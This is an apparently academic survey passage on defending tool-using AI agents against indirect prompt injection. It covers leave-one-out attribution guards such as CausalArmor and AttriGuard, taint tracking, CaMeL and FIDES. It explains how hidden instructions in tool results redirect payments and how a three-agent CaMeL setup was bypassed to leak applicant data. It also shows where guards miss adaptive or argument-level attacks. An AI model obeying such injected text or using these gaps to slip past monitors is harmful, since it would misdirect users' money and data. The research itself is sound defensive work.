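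Testing more components requires stronger evidence for each pair. Ten components form 90 ordered pairs, since A may influence B without B influencing A. At 5% significance, a system with no influence between components would produce an average of 4.5 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, giving 0.05/90, or about 0.00056. This raises z_α to 3.45 and the requirement to about 470 replays per arm. If each pair had its own two arms, testing all 90 pairs would take about 84,600 replays.

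An analyst can reduce that number considerably by changing one component's output and measuring the effect on all nine others in the same replay. With one altered arm for each of the ten components and one shared unaltered arm, at 470 replays per arm, the design would need 11 × 470 = 5,170 replays. This design measures total effects, so the analyst would need further replays with other components held fixed to find out which influences are direct.

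Using the same payments in both arms also reduces the number needed. Suppose the leading wording turns a rejection into a wrong approval for 12% of payments and does the reverse for 2%. The net rise is still 10 percentage points, but a paired test needs only about 108 payments, each replayed once with each wording. The payments should all be different, because 200 replays of a single invoice measure the effect of framing on that invoice alone.

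Small effects still take many replays to detect. A rise from 10% to 12% requires about 3,800 per arm, even without correcting for multiple tests. A framing test that finds no effect with 200 replays per arm is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but only weak evidence against a small one.

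## Attributing an agent's action to the inputs that drove it

A payment assistant has to judge a transfer before the money leaves, and replaying every payment a few hundred times would take far too long. A guard, software that checks an agent's proposed actions before they run, needs a quicker way to estimate which inputs drove the action. Researchers have developed most of these methods to counter indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page, email or tool result that the agent will read.

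### Instructions hidden in tool results

A language model receives the user's request and the results of its tool calls as one sequence of text. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the defining weakness is that the model treats all of this text as equally authoritative, regardless of source. If the roofer's record contains an instruction to pay somebody else, the planner may follow it as if the user had written it. Under the permission criterion, this is undue influence because the record is an untrusted input, meaning content from a source with no authority to instruct the system.

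Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, had called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a conference in June 2026. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that filtering out malicious text treats only the symptom if the agent's authority stays unlimited, and that limiting authority without modelling untrusted influence addresses only part of the cause.

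Finding a hidden instruction does not show that it affected anything. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark for explaining agents' actions, includes a run in which a tool result contained an injected instruction and the agent carried on with the user's task. The benchmark labels the user's request as the cause of the action and the instruction as a distractor. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) found that two detectors built to recognise injections were better at spotting failed attacks than successful ones on both models it tested. This is likely because a blatant instruction is easy for a detector to spot and for the model to reject. To stop undue influence, a guard needs to measure an input's effect on the action.

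One way to trace an action to its inputs is to examine attention, the internal weights that set how much each part of the text contributes to the model's next word. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) relies on the finding that attention shifts from the user's task to the injected data during an attack. Reading attention requires access to the model's internals, which providers of commercial models rarely give. Two other guards, CausalArmor and AttriGuard, instead change what a model reads and check whether the proposed action still looks likely.

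### Leave-one-out scores

A leave-one-out score measures how much less likely an action becomes when one input is missing. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, define it as

Δ_X(Y) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

where C is everything the agent has read, Y is the action it proposes, and X is either the user's request or one tool result. A score of 0 means that removing X makes no difference. A large positive score means that the action depended heavily on X.

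CausalArmor calculates these scores only when the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending money or writing a file, where a mistake could do serious or irreversible harm. It then divides each score by the number of tokens in the proposed action:

Δ̄_X(Y) = Δ_X(Y) / |Y|

The guard flags a tool result S if its score exceeds that of the user's request U, less a margin τ:

Δ̄_S > Δ̄_U − τ

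At τ = 0, the rule flags any tool result that supports the action more than the user's request does. A larger τ flags more tool results, and a negative τ flags fewer.

The table below gives invented figures for three transfers, each 20 tokens long, using natural logarithms. In the first transfer, the user supplies Alice's account number and the record only confirms the invoice. In the second, the record contains an instruction to pay someone else. In the third, the user names Alice and the record supplies her account number.

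| Transfer | log P, full context | log P, without request | log P, without record | Request's score per token | Record's score per token | Flagged at τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User supplies the number | −4 | −44 | −10 | 2.0 | 0.3 | No |
| Record redirects the payment | −4 | −6 | −44 | 0.1 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Record supplies Alice's number | −4 | −18 | −34 | 0.7 | 1.5 | Yes |

For the redirected payment, removing the request lowers the log-probability by only 2, or 0.1 per token, because the instruction in the record is enough to produce the transfer. Removing the record lowers it by 40, or 2.0 per token, which makes each token about seven times less likely on average, so the rule correctly flags the record.

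It also flags the harmless lookup, because the planner was very unlikely to guess Alice's account number. With these figures, setting τ to −1 would fix the mistake. The record's score of 1.5 in the lookup would then fall below the 1.7 needed for a flag, while its score of 2.0 in the redirected payment would still exceed the 1.1 needed there. Tests would have to show whether one margin can separate real cases this neatly.

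Dividing by length has no effect at τ = 0, since it shrinks both sides of the comparison equally. Without the division, any other fixed margin would treat long and short actions differently. A gap of 20 between two undivided scores is 1 per token in a 20-token transfer but 0.25 in an 80-token one.

Many commercial models do not report the probabilities that the formula needs, so CausalArmor uses a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, as a stand-in. In a single batch, the stand-in scores the action given the full context, the context without the request, and the context without each tool result. These scores measure how strongly each input supports the action in the stand-in, and the inputs might affect the agent differently. Kim and colleagues tested stand-ins of several sizes for an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro. Those above 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those above 12 billion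 caught nearly all.

When an action is flagged, the guard has another model rewrite the flagged tool result instead of blocking the action. That model is told to remove any instructions and keep the facts relevant to the user's request. The guard also replaces the agent's reasoning after that result with a placeholder, because the agent may already have accepted the instruction as part of its plan. The agent then chooses its action again. When the researchers left the reasoning in place, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

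Removing one input at a time can miss influence that redundant inputs share, as in the example of the three retrievers. Kim and colleagues suggest testing groups of inputs as future work. They found that the multi-turn attacks in their benchmark still depended on one decisive passage, which removing single inputs can detect.

### How well CausalArmor stops attacks

Kim and colleagues tested the guard on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates agents working in banking, travel, office and Slack settings. They used its standard attack and two new ones of their own. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack, the success rate of the most effective attack, and the time taken relative to an unguarded agent.

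| Agent's model | Tasks completed, unguarded → guarded | Best attack's success, unguarded → guarded | Relative time without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.6% → 56.3% | 32.5% → 0.6% | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.4% → 82.5% | 19.0% → 0.5% | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8% → 86.6% | 8.9% → 0.1% | 1.22 |

The protection is strong, but cleaning only the flagged results still lowered task completion by 6 to 7 percentage points on the two better models. PromptArmor, which has a language model clean every tool result, lowered completion by about 15 points on both.

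A harder benchmark, DoomArena, gives the attacker access to the conversation and lets it change a shop's product catalogue in response. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, attacks succeeded 88.9% of the time without a guard and 3.7% of the time with CausalArmor. CausalArmor reduced task completion without an attack from 73.6% to 71.0%. PiGuard, a trained classifier, cut attack success to 5.6%, but completion fell to 55.1%.

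The paper also proves a bound on the chance that an attack succeeds at any point in an episode of T steps:

P(success) ≤ T × m × e^−(β + γ)

Here m is the number of malicious actions available. Without the cleaned text, the agent favours the right action by at least β in log-probability, and the cleaned text adds at least γ to that margin. With T = 10, m = 5 and β + γ = 8, the bound is about 1.7%.

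This result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the score misses an injection, the guard cleans nothing, and the proof then holds only if the agent prefers the right action with the injection still in its input. The bound shows how risk falls once detection and cleaning have worked, but it does not estimate how often the score detects an attack, so the evidence for the score has to come from the benchmarks.

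### Weakening commands while keeping the information

Removing a whole tool result takes away its facts along with any instructions, which is why the leave-one-out rule flags a harmless lookup. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, try to remove only the power to command. They define the control effect of outside content on a tool call c as

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p⁰(c)

where p(c) is the probability of the call in the real context. The comparison probability, p⁰(c), comes from an ideal context in which the outside content still supplies facts but can no longer steer the agent. If the record merely supplies Alice's account number, the call should be about equally likely in both contexts, and the control effect should be near 0. If the record orders a payment to somebody else, the call should become much less likely once the order loses its force.

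Nobody can construct the ideal context exactly, so AttriGuard approximates it by rewriting the tool results. A language model first turns structured data into plain sentences, because agents are prone to execute text that looks like a tool call. It then changes direct address into reported speech, so an order to pay somebody else becomes a statement that the text contains a request for that payment. An optional third step weakens claims that an action is necessary.

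The same agent model then proposes its next step again, given the user's request, its actual past actions and the rewritten tool results. Keeping the past actions fixed prevents the replay from diverging from the original run for unrelated reasons. The guard allows the original call only if an equivalent call appears in the replay. Otherwise it returns an empty result with a warning, and the agent continues with the user's task.

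This comparison has to tolerate harmless variation, such as a transfer memo that changes from "March invoice" to "Invoice for March" in the replay, but still catch a change of payee. AttriGuard first checks that both proposals use the same tool. If their arguments also match, apart from formatting, the call passes. If the arguments differ, another language model is given the user's request and both versions, and judges whether the original call is still consistent with the request.

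In tests on GPT-4.1-mini, each part of the design improved either task completion or resistance to attacks. With the standard settings, the agent completed 70.6% of ordinary tasks and no attacks succeeded. Requiring exact matches lowered completion to 64.7%. Making the agent act on the rewritten text, with no separate replay, lowered it to 61.8%, because rewriting can damage details that the agent needs. Using only the first rewriting step raised completion to 76.5% but let 12.2% of attacks succeed.

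He and colleagues ran their main tests on AgentDojo with four models and four fixed attacks. With AttriGuard, the attack success rate was 0%. They reported a loss of about 3% in ordinary task completion, but the effect varied by model. Completion rose from 57.6% to 67.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 59.8% to 54.4% with Llama 3.3 70B. An agent with AttriGuard used about twice as many tokens and took about three times as long as one without it. CaMeL, which plans the agent's actions before it reads any outside data, also stopped every attack, but on Gemini it completed only 38.0% of ordinary tasks.

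Tests with fixed attacks make a defence look stronger than it is, because a determined attacker will adapt to it. In a second test, the researchers gave an automated attacker full knowledge of AttriGuard and 200 attempts at each of 61 tasks. It succeeded on 6.6% of the tasks with Gemini 2.5 and 9.8% with Llama. On Gemini, the same attacker succeeded against two other guards, PromptArmor and MELON, on 29.5% and 82.0% of tasks. Extending the search to 500 attempts produced no further successes against AttriGuard. The Gemini figure for AttriGuard represents only 4 of 61 tasks, so its 95% interval is about 3% to 16%, but the advantage over the other two guards is too large to be chance.

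All the successful attacks were meant to make the agent visit a particular website. Visiting a website can be a reasonable step in many tasks, so the agent would do it without being ordered to. In these cases the user's request and the outside text both support the action, and weakening commands cannot separate helpful suggestions from harmful ones.

### The same payment with the account number from another source

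An ordinary attack test cannot show whether an influence score responds to authorisation, because the outside text, the proposed action and its authorisation all change together between a normal run and an attacked one. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) separates these factors with 24 matched cases. In one case, the user asks for a transfer to Alice. The user gives her account number in one version, and a legitimate tool supplies it in the other. The authorisation, number, action and intended effect are the same in both.

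The cases cover four actions, with six cases each: sending money, sending an email, adding a person to a calendar event and adding a user to Slack. The researchers scored them with a margin like CausalArmor's, which is the support from the user's request minus the support from untrusted content. Lower values look more like an attack. The researchers could not obtain the code, so they reconstructed the calculation from the published description. The result therefore applies to the score as Kim and colleagues define it and may not match their software exactly.

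Moving the number from the user to the tool made all 24 cases look more like an attack, whether Llama 3.3 70B or Gemma 3 12B calculated the score. The average change was −1.18 with Llama (95% interval −1.28 to −1.08) and −1.01 with Gemma (−1.15 to −0.88). The Llama change consisted of a 0.43 fall in support from the user's request and a 0.75 rise in support from the tool. The score measured influence correctly, since the agent did depend on the tool for the number.

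The researchers then changed the authorised action into an unauthorised one of the same type, such as a transfer to Mallory. This also shifted the score towards an attack, by an average of 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma, so the score contains information about real violations. But the harmless move shifted it further, by an average of 0.65 more with Llama (0.45 to 0.86) and 0.50 more with Gemma (0.18 to 0.82).

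The finding holds on average but less consistently in individual cases. The harmless move produced the larger shift in 23 of 24 cases with Llama but only 14 with Gemma, so not every lookup looks worse than every violation.

Ahad and colleagues tried every possible threshold for a guard, and none separated authorised from unauthorised actions as τ = −1 did in the invented example. At τ = 0, the Llama score flagged 62.5% of authorised actions and 75.0% of unauthorised ones. Thresholds that flagged no authorised actions flagged only 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with Llama (25.0%) and 18 of 48 with Gemma (37.5%).

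This is good evidence that a leave-one-out margin does not measure permission, but weaker evidence about how many attacks CausalArmor would miss, because the researchers supplied the unauthorised actions for scoring. In a successful attack, the agent proposes the action itself because the injected text has overridden the user's request. That may produce a much wider gap in the scores, which would explain why CausalArmor stops nearly all attacks in benchmarks.

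The cases are constructed, so they also cannot show how common harmless lookups are. To check that such lookups arise, the researchers looked at 29 privileged decisions in ordinary benchmark tasks. CausalArmor depends on the user's request being the dominant influence in normal use. In this small sample, the request dominated in 75.0% of decisions where the user had supplied the needed value, but in only 16.7% where the agent had to find it. *SecPO* (2026) describes similar tasks in another benchmark, AgentDyn, where a later action depends on untrusted data that a tool has returned.

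### From a score to a blocked payment

Guards with more elaborate rules than a threshold also had trouble with the matched cases. AgentWatcher picks out the influential text and has a language model judge it against written rules. It separated the actions usefully when the outside text agreed with the user, flagging 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the outside text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 48. A conflict is a reasonable cause for alarm, but if a guard stops every action whenever there is one, anyone who can write to the record can prevent Alice from being paid.

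In 240 tests on each type of action, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 36.3 percentage points fewer unauthorised actions blocked to 14.6 points more. The result does not show that AttriGuard blocks authorised actions more often, and it provides no evidence that AttriGuard can distinguish the two types.

A live experiment gave a much more favourable result. Ahad and colleagues ran an agent on 14 natural tasks, with and without AttriGuard, and repeated each combination five times. When the outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without the guard (24.3%) and in 2 of 70 with it (2.9%), a reduction of 21.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.3 to 42.9). They had predicted that the guard would do more damage to authorised outcomes when the outside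 text conflicted with the request than when it agreed, but the difference was in the opposite direction.

The results of the two experiments are compatible because an agent keeps working after a blocked proposal. During the live runs with conflicting text, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised proposals, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user had asked. It also blocked 9 authorised proposals, and the agent did not recover in any of those runs. The authorised outcome occurred in 54.3% of the conflict runs without the guard and 67.1% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

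For someone deciding whether to install the guard, the live result matters more than the rate of blocking because it records where the money went. However, it covers only 14 tasks and one fixed conflicting instruction, which nobody had adapted to the defence. The same experiment suggests that the guard also interferes with ordinary use. With no conflicting text, the authorised outcome fell from 41 to 35 of 70 runs in a clean setting, and from 60 to 52 of 70 when the outside text agreed with the user. These losses are larger than the 3% that He and colleagues report, although 14 tasks are too few to be conclusive.

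Benchmarks that check only whether the task succeeded can hide such losses. In 13 of the 420 live runs, the agent passed the task's own test even though the effect the user had authorised did not occur. For the payment assistant, the test should check the payee, account and amount of the transfer that went through, rather than rely on a plausible final message to the user.

### Labelling permission for each decision

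In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested agents' behaviour against permissions set separately for each part of an action. In each of their 450 tasks, a model chooses its next action given eight pieces of context, such as the user's current request, a trusted lookup, an old memory or an outside note. They labelled every piece separately for the choice of tool and for two of the tool's arguments, which gave 10,800 labels.

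A piece of context is valid for a decision if its source has the authority to determine that decision and it supports the right answer. It is invalid if its source lacks that authority and it supports a competing answer, whether or not it is false or malicious. Nearly everything else is neutral. For example, an out-of-date email address is neutral for the decision to send an email, because it doesn't suggest a different tool, but it is invalid for the choice of recipient.

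Even with written rules, people often disagreed about these labels. Three outside annotators with PhD-level training independently relabelled 300 of the decisions, and all three chose the same label 67.1% of the time. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.608. Their consensus matched the researchers' original labels 78.9% of the time. This agreement is moderate to good, but the remaining disagreement limits how precisely anyone can measure undue influence. A designer who wants a guard to enforce permissions will have to write them in more detail than these rules.

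The main experiment added one statement to the context and changed only the words that marked its source as trusted or untrusted. Across five open-weight models, this change altered the model's decision in 5.4% of cases where the statement competed with the right answer and 1.7% of cases where it supported the right answer. The rate for competing statements ranged from 0.8% with Qwen3-4B to 15.0% with DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

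Most of the changes counted in the 5.4% were improvements, so it should not be read as a failure rate. When the marker on a competing statement changed from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of decisions went from wrong to right and 1.2% went from right to wrong. If a model takes authority into account, its decision should change in some of these cases, as in a provenance swap.

Comparing the effect of an untrusted statement with that of no statement gives a better indication of undue influence. The models were wrong 6.7% of the time with no added statement and 9.5% of the time with a competing statement marked as untrusted. Their internal preferences moved more than their decisions did. A trusted competing statement lowered support for the right answer by 2.08 on a log-odds scale, and an untrusted one lowered it by 1.10, about half as much.

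Good evidence can mask this remaining influence. In one task, the current user authorised two bags on a flight and an old memory mentioned four. With all its inputs, Qwen3-4B answered two. Without the user's authorisation it answered four, and without either the authorisation or the old memory it answered two again. The same pattern of right, wrong and right answers appeared in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons. An agent that passes every test with complete records might therefore still rely on an unauthorised source when a lookup fails.

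When the prompt included an explicit policy on which sources had authority, errors caused by or coinciding with an untrusted competitor fell from 14.9% to 9.5% overall. They fell from 20.8% to 2.7% for Mistral Small, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite showed no clear benefit.

Liao and colleagues tested how models respond to a written label in the prompt, which is different from a system that tracks where data came from. Their tasks deliberately mix authorised and unauthorised context, so the rates are weak evidence of how often errors occur in everyday use. Their experiment tests the agent, whereas the matched cases of Ahad and colleagues test the guard's score. A guard could measure permission poorly while monitoring an agent that respects permission well, or the reverse.

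### The case for the defences

CausalArmor can be defended well against the objection from the matched cases, because a flag on a harmless lookup only sends the record for cleaning. If the cleaning preserves Alice's account number, the payment still goes through. Ahad and colleagues reconstructed the guard and found that it intervened in 18 of 26 ordinary decisions, with cleaning taking an average of 2.4 seconds each time. They did not show that the interventions made tasks fail. A false alarm from such a guard mainly causes delay, provided that the cleaning removes instructions and keeps facts. The same score would be a poor basis for refusing payments outright.

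AttriGuard also excludes full delegation from its claim. In full delegation, the user authorises outside content to determine exactly what an attacker wants to control, for example by asking the agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. Partial delegation remains in scope. If the user asks the agent to read a web page and then email Alice or Bob depending on the page's language, the page may determine which of them receives the email, but an email to Carol would still be a violation.

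The exclusion is reasonable, because no test of influence can find a violation where the user has granted the influence. He and colleagues say that attribution is correct in such cases and that a check on whether the delegated content is authentic is missing. Excluding these cases, along with attacks that only change the agent's text, removed 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases from their AgentDojo tests. Even if every excluded attack had succeeded, the overall attack success rate would have been 6.6%. But the share of excluded cases reflects how the benchmark's designers wrote their tasks, and an assistant whose users routinely say "pay whatever the invoice says" would face many more cases that the guard does not cover.

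If an instruction in the record changes the payee of a payment, AttriGuard should detect it. But if the record lists a fraudster's account number under Alice's name, a transfer to that account would pass the replay, just as it passes the permission test.

Both problems are easier to handle if the guard scores the influence on each argument separately. A single score for the whole transfer mixes the payee, which the record is not allowed to determine, with the account number, which it is. With separate scores, strong influence from the record on the payee would be grounds for stopping the payment. Strong influence on the account number would be normal coupling, and the guard could instead check the number against the bank's own register.

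Some other defences are also weakest against attacks on arguments. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) suppresses hidden instructions by adjusting the model's activations as it reads tool results, but it resisted only 13 of 18 attacks that changed a value inside an otherwise legitimate call. Russinovich takes this as a reason to add controls that record where each argument came from.

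## Tracking information flow with labels

A system can control influence without estimating it. It can label each piece of data by source, carry the labels along as components use the data, and check them before any consequential action. Computer security researchers call this taint tracking or, more broadly, information-flow control. In the payment assistant, anything derived from the retriever's record would carry an "untrusted" label, and a rule could forbid using untrusted data to choose the payee.

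### Noninterference and its exceptions

The strictest rule of this kind is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing it does can influence what the other part later observes. If t stands for the trusted inputs, u for the untrusted inputs and Y for the protected outcome, noninterference requires

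Y(t, u) = Y(t, u′) for all t, u and u′.

Swapping in a record that names a different payee tests this equation for only one pair of records, but noninterference requires the equation to hold for every record that anyone could write.

A payment assistant that met this standard for the whole transfer would be useless, because the account number has to come from the record. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) similarly points out that full noninterference for secrets would essentially stop an agent from calling any tool with publicly visible effects once it had called one that might read secret data. Language models add a further difficulty because any token may weakly affect any later token. *GIF* (2026) therefore argues that an analysis demanding zero flow is either too cautious or requires too much computation.

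Practical systems therefore allow two kinds of exception. Declassification releases secret data to someone who could not otherwise read it, such as when the assistant gives the user's name to the roofer's bank. Endorsement lets untrusted data affect a trusted decision, for example after the bank's register confirms that the account number belongs to Alice.

An attacker may try to trigger an exception to the rules that restrict who can read data, so some systems add a safeguard called robust declassification. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, can allow data to reach an unauthorised reader only if no untrusted data could have influenced the decision to send it.

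### How one document taints everything after it

Labels need a rule for combining them. In the simplest scheme for integrity, data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything made from both is untrusted:

T ⊔ U = U

The join, written ⊔, gives the less permissive of two labels. Secrecy labels work similarly. If Ann and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carl another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

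In the payment assistant, the user's request starts as trusted and the record as untrusted. A basic planner puts both into one conversation, which makes the conversation untrusted. The draft and the verdict of a reviewer that reads it inherit that label. If only trusted data may trigger a transfer, the system blocks the payment, and would do so even if the user had supplied the account number and the planner had not used the record. It would also block a payment to the next supplier if the user asked for it in the same conversation.

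The label shows that the record could have affected the draft, but not that it did. Restrictive labels therefore spread to outputs that the labeled data may not have affected, which security researchers call label creep. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied programs from 2,103 families of open-source repositories and found that 12% to 14% of the inputs inserted into prompts did not reach the model's output. On a single call, merging all the labels is therefore right for about seven inputs in eight. The larger problem is that the errors accumulate, because each output becomes an input to later calls.

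Passing messages through intermediaries makes label creep worse. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico et al., 2026) simulated teams of agents that keep every label they receive. In tasks of 20 tool calls, 4 of them sensitive, routing everything through a central orchestrator raised the share of calls affected by a sensitive label by about 5 percentage points over direct communication. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also reduced the spread, but neither this nor direct communication could prevent it, because one agent often needs another's sensitive output. The simulation used no language models, so it measures how far labels spread, not how many real tasks would fail.

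### Passing on only the labels that mattered

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, try to drop the labels of documents that the model did not need. After the model has produced an output, their method tests whether the output would be almost as likely given only the documents with a more permissive label. It measures likelihood by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the output's tokens. With two labels, the test is

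perplexity(output | trusted documents) − perplexity(output | all documents) ≤ λ

where λ is the tolerance.

Suppose the user has supplied Alice's account number and the record confirms it. The mean token probability might be 0.90 with the record and 0.85 without it. Removing the record would then raise perplexity from 1.11 to 1.18, which is within the tolerance of 0.2 that the researchers used for agents. If only the record contains the account number, the mean might fall to 0.30 without it. Perplexity would rise to 3.33, so the untrusted label would stay. The method therefore helps when the record is redundant, but an ordinary lookup still needs an endorsement.

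If the output passes, the system discards it and runs the model again on the trusted documents alone. This step matters more than the test's accuracy, because even if the test wrongly judges a document irrelevant, none of that document's content can reach the new output. The document can still affect whether the system drops its label.

The method's mistakes instead reduce the quality of the answers. In one experiment, GPT-4 generated 3,465 questions about pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles. Merging the labels was too strict for 647 of them, and the method, using a small Llama 2 model, corrected about 57% of those. But in 23% of the cases where it relaxed a label, it had dropped an article that the answer needed. The method did better on 40 short agent conversations, where the same model correctly relaxed 17 of the 20 labels that could be relaxed and wrongly relaxed one other.

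When an answer depended on the untrusted document, regenerating it without that document lowered its overlap with the correct answer by 0.31 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the payment assistant, a planner that lost the record this way might invent an account number, and that number would carry a trusted label. A trusted label rules out influence from untrusted sources, but it doesn't show that the content is true.

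Xu and colleagues instead accept a small, stated rate of missed labels. Their tool, Sightline, measures the model's attention to each input and learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate real use. They prove that, to a first approximation, an input can affect a transformer's output only through attention to it. They also prove that an input can have a decisive influence even when it receives little attention. Other signals are unreliable too. Measures based on small changes to the input shrink towards zero when the model is confident, and leave-one-out scores miss duplicated content.

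With its threshold set to miss about 1% of true flows, Sightline removed 44% to 66% of the false ones. In a test on an agent, it removed about half of the label creep, and no attack got past the integrity rule. But the 1% is an average over programs similar to those used to set the threshold. The guarantee does not cover a deliberate attack, because an attacker who can write to the record has a strong incentive to make it unusual.

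### CaMeL: planning before reading

A system can avoid much of this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the planner. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent will call and in what order. The quarantined model extracts or summarises untrusted data when the program needs it, but cannot call tools.

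For the roofer's invoice, the program would look up Alice's record, use the quarantined model to extract the account number, and send the money to that account with Alice as the payee. An instruction in the record to make a second payment would have no effect, because the program contains no second payment and the privileged model never reads the record.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new one. The record can still corrupt the values that pass through the program, so a separate layer tracks which data each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call. For example, a sentence in the record could cause the quarantined model to extract the wrong account number, and only a policy on that argument would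 stop the payment.

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that a program running under CaMeL can still leak a secret through its running time, its errors or the number of times it repeats a step. They add that CaMeL trusts the user's prompt and does not inspect its final output, which could pass an attacker's instruction on to the user.

The guarantee can fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without additional policies, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the database passed harmlessly through the first two agents as data. The orchestrator then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The same could happen if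 the planner's draft quoted the record and the reviewer treated the draft as its instructions.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. In the benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The difference between the two defenses is small, but the three-agent attack shows that someone who knows the system can exploit the weakness.

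### FIDES: hiding results from the planner

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, lets the planner choose each step as it goes instead of fixing the whole program in advance. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading the data. In the payment assistant, the planner would request a transfer to Alice using the stored account number, and the conversation would remain trusted.

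Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. One policy permits consequential actions only when the data that influenced them is trusted, and another permits sending data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. A policy can also set different rules for each argument, such as requiring a trusted recipient for a message but accepting untrusted text.

Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the hidden data. FIDES can have a quarantined model answer a question in a restricted format, such as yes or no, and a policy can endorse the answer because it carries at most one bit. This works well against planted instructions, which don't fit in one bit. It works less well when the planner can ask many questions, since 27 yes-or-no answers can encode an eight-digit account number, or when one bit is enough to determine the outcome, as with a reviewer's verdict.

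The formal guarantee is explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It covers data that tools copy or transform, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools. For example, if the agent pays an invoice only when a confidential file marks it as overdue, the payment reveals that the file marks it as overdue.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. With the policies enforced, no attack truly succeeded against FIDES or against a basic planner with labels. This result is partly due to the test setup, because the researchers labelled a field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Developers of a real system would have to choose labels without knowing the attacks.

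The advantage of FIDES over the basic planner is therefore that it can complete more ordinary tasks. The table shows the share each completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| Setting | Basic planner, no policies | Basic planner, policies enforced | FIDES, policies enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
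| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed 50% of tasks on average across the four settings, compared with 42% for the basic planner under the same policies and 84% for the basic planner without them. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's advantage over the basic planner under policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Some of the remaining failures are intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

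### The cost of isolation

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. Tallam and Miller report that it completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks in its developers' tests. He et al. compared CaMeL with AttriGuard and found that CaMeL stopped every attack, but its completion rate on ordinary tasks was about 20 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's. On Llama 3.3 70B, completion fell from 59.8% to 37.0%.

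They put the extra computation at about five times the tokens, but their measurements vary by model. CaMeL used about 4 times as many input tokens as an unprotected agent on Llama and nearly 11 times as many on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the average task took 165 seconds instead of 11. These figures probably overstate the loss of completed tasks with current models. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss under multi-CaMeL tended to shrink as models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest ones.

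Other successors from 2026 address particular gaps. *SPA* (2026) also plans first, but its labels cover the conditions under which a step runs:

label of a step = pc ⊔ (labels of all its inputs)

Here pc is the label of the context in which the step runs, including the data that determined whether it would run. If the assistant pays only when the record marks an invoice as overdue, the payment step becomes untrusted, even if the user supplied the payee, account number and amount. This captures influence through branches, but it also blocks more legitimate actions. SPA keeps its labels from one request to the next, so an attacker cannot evade them by waiting for a later request.

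*APPA* (2026) tries to recover when a label blocks an action, whereas earlier systems would abort. It completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. If the runs were independent, this result is still consistent with attacks of the same kind succeeding up to about 0.2% of the time.

Labels on copied text would miss influence that survives paraphrase or affects a later decision. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tracks such influence with a tool called NeuroTaint, which found 187 of the 200 flows in a benchmark. A small language model then judged which flows were unsafe. It raised no false alarms but caught only 63% of the unsafe flows.

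### What labels and causal tests can establish

Labels can give guarantees about inputs that nobody has tested. A tester using replays will find a rare trigger phrase in the record only if they happen to try it, but CaMeL prevents any phrase in the record from reaching the planner. This guarantee holds only if the labels are correct and the tracker covers every channel, including any log file that two components share.

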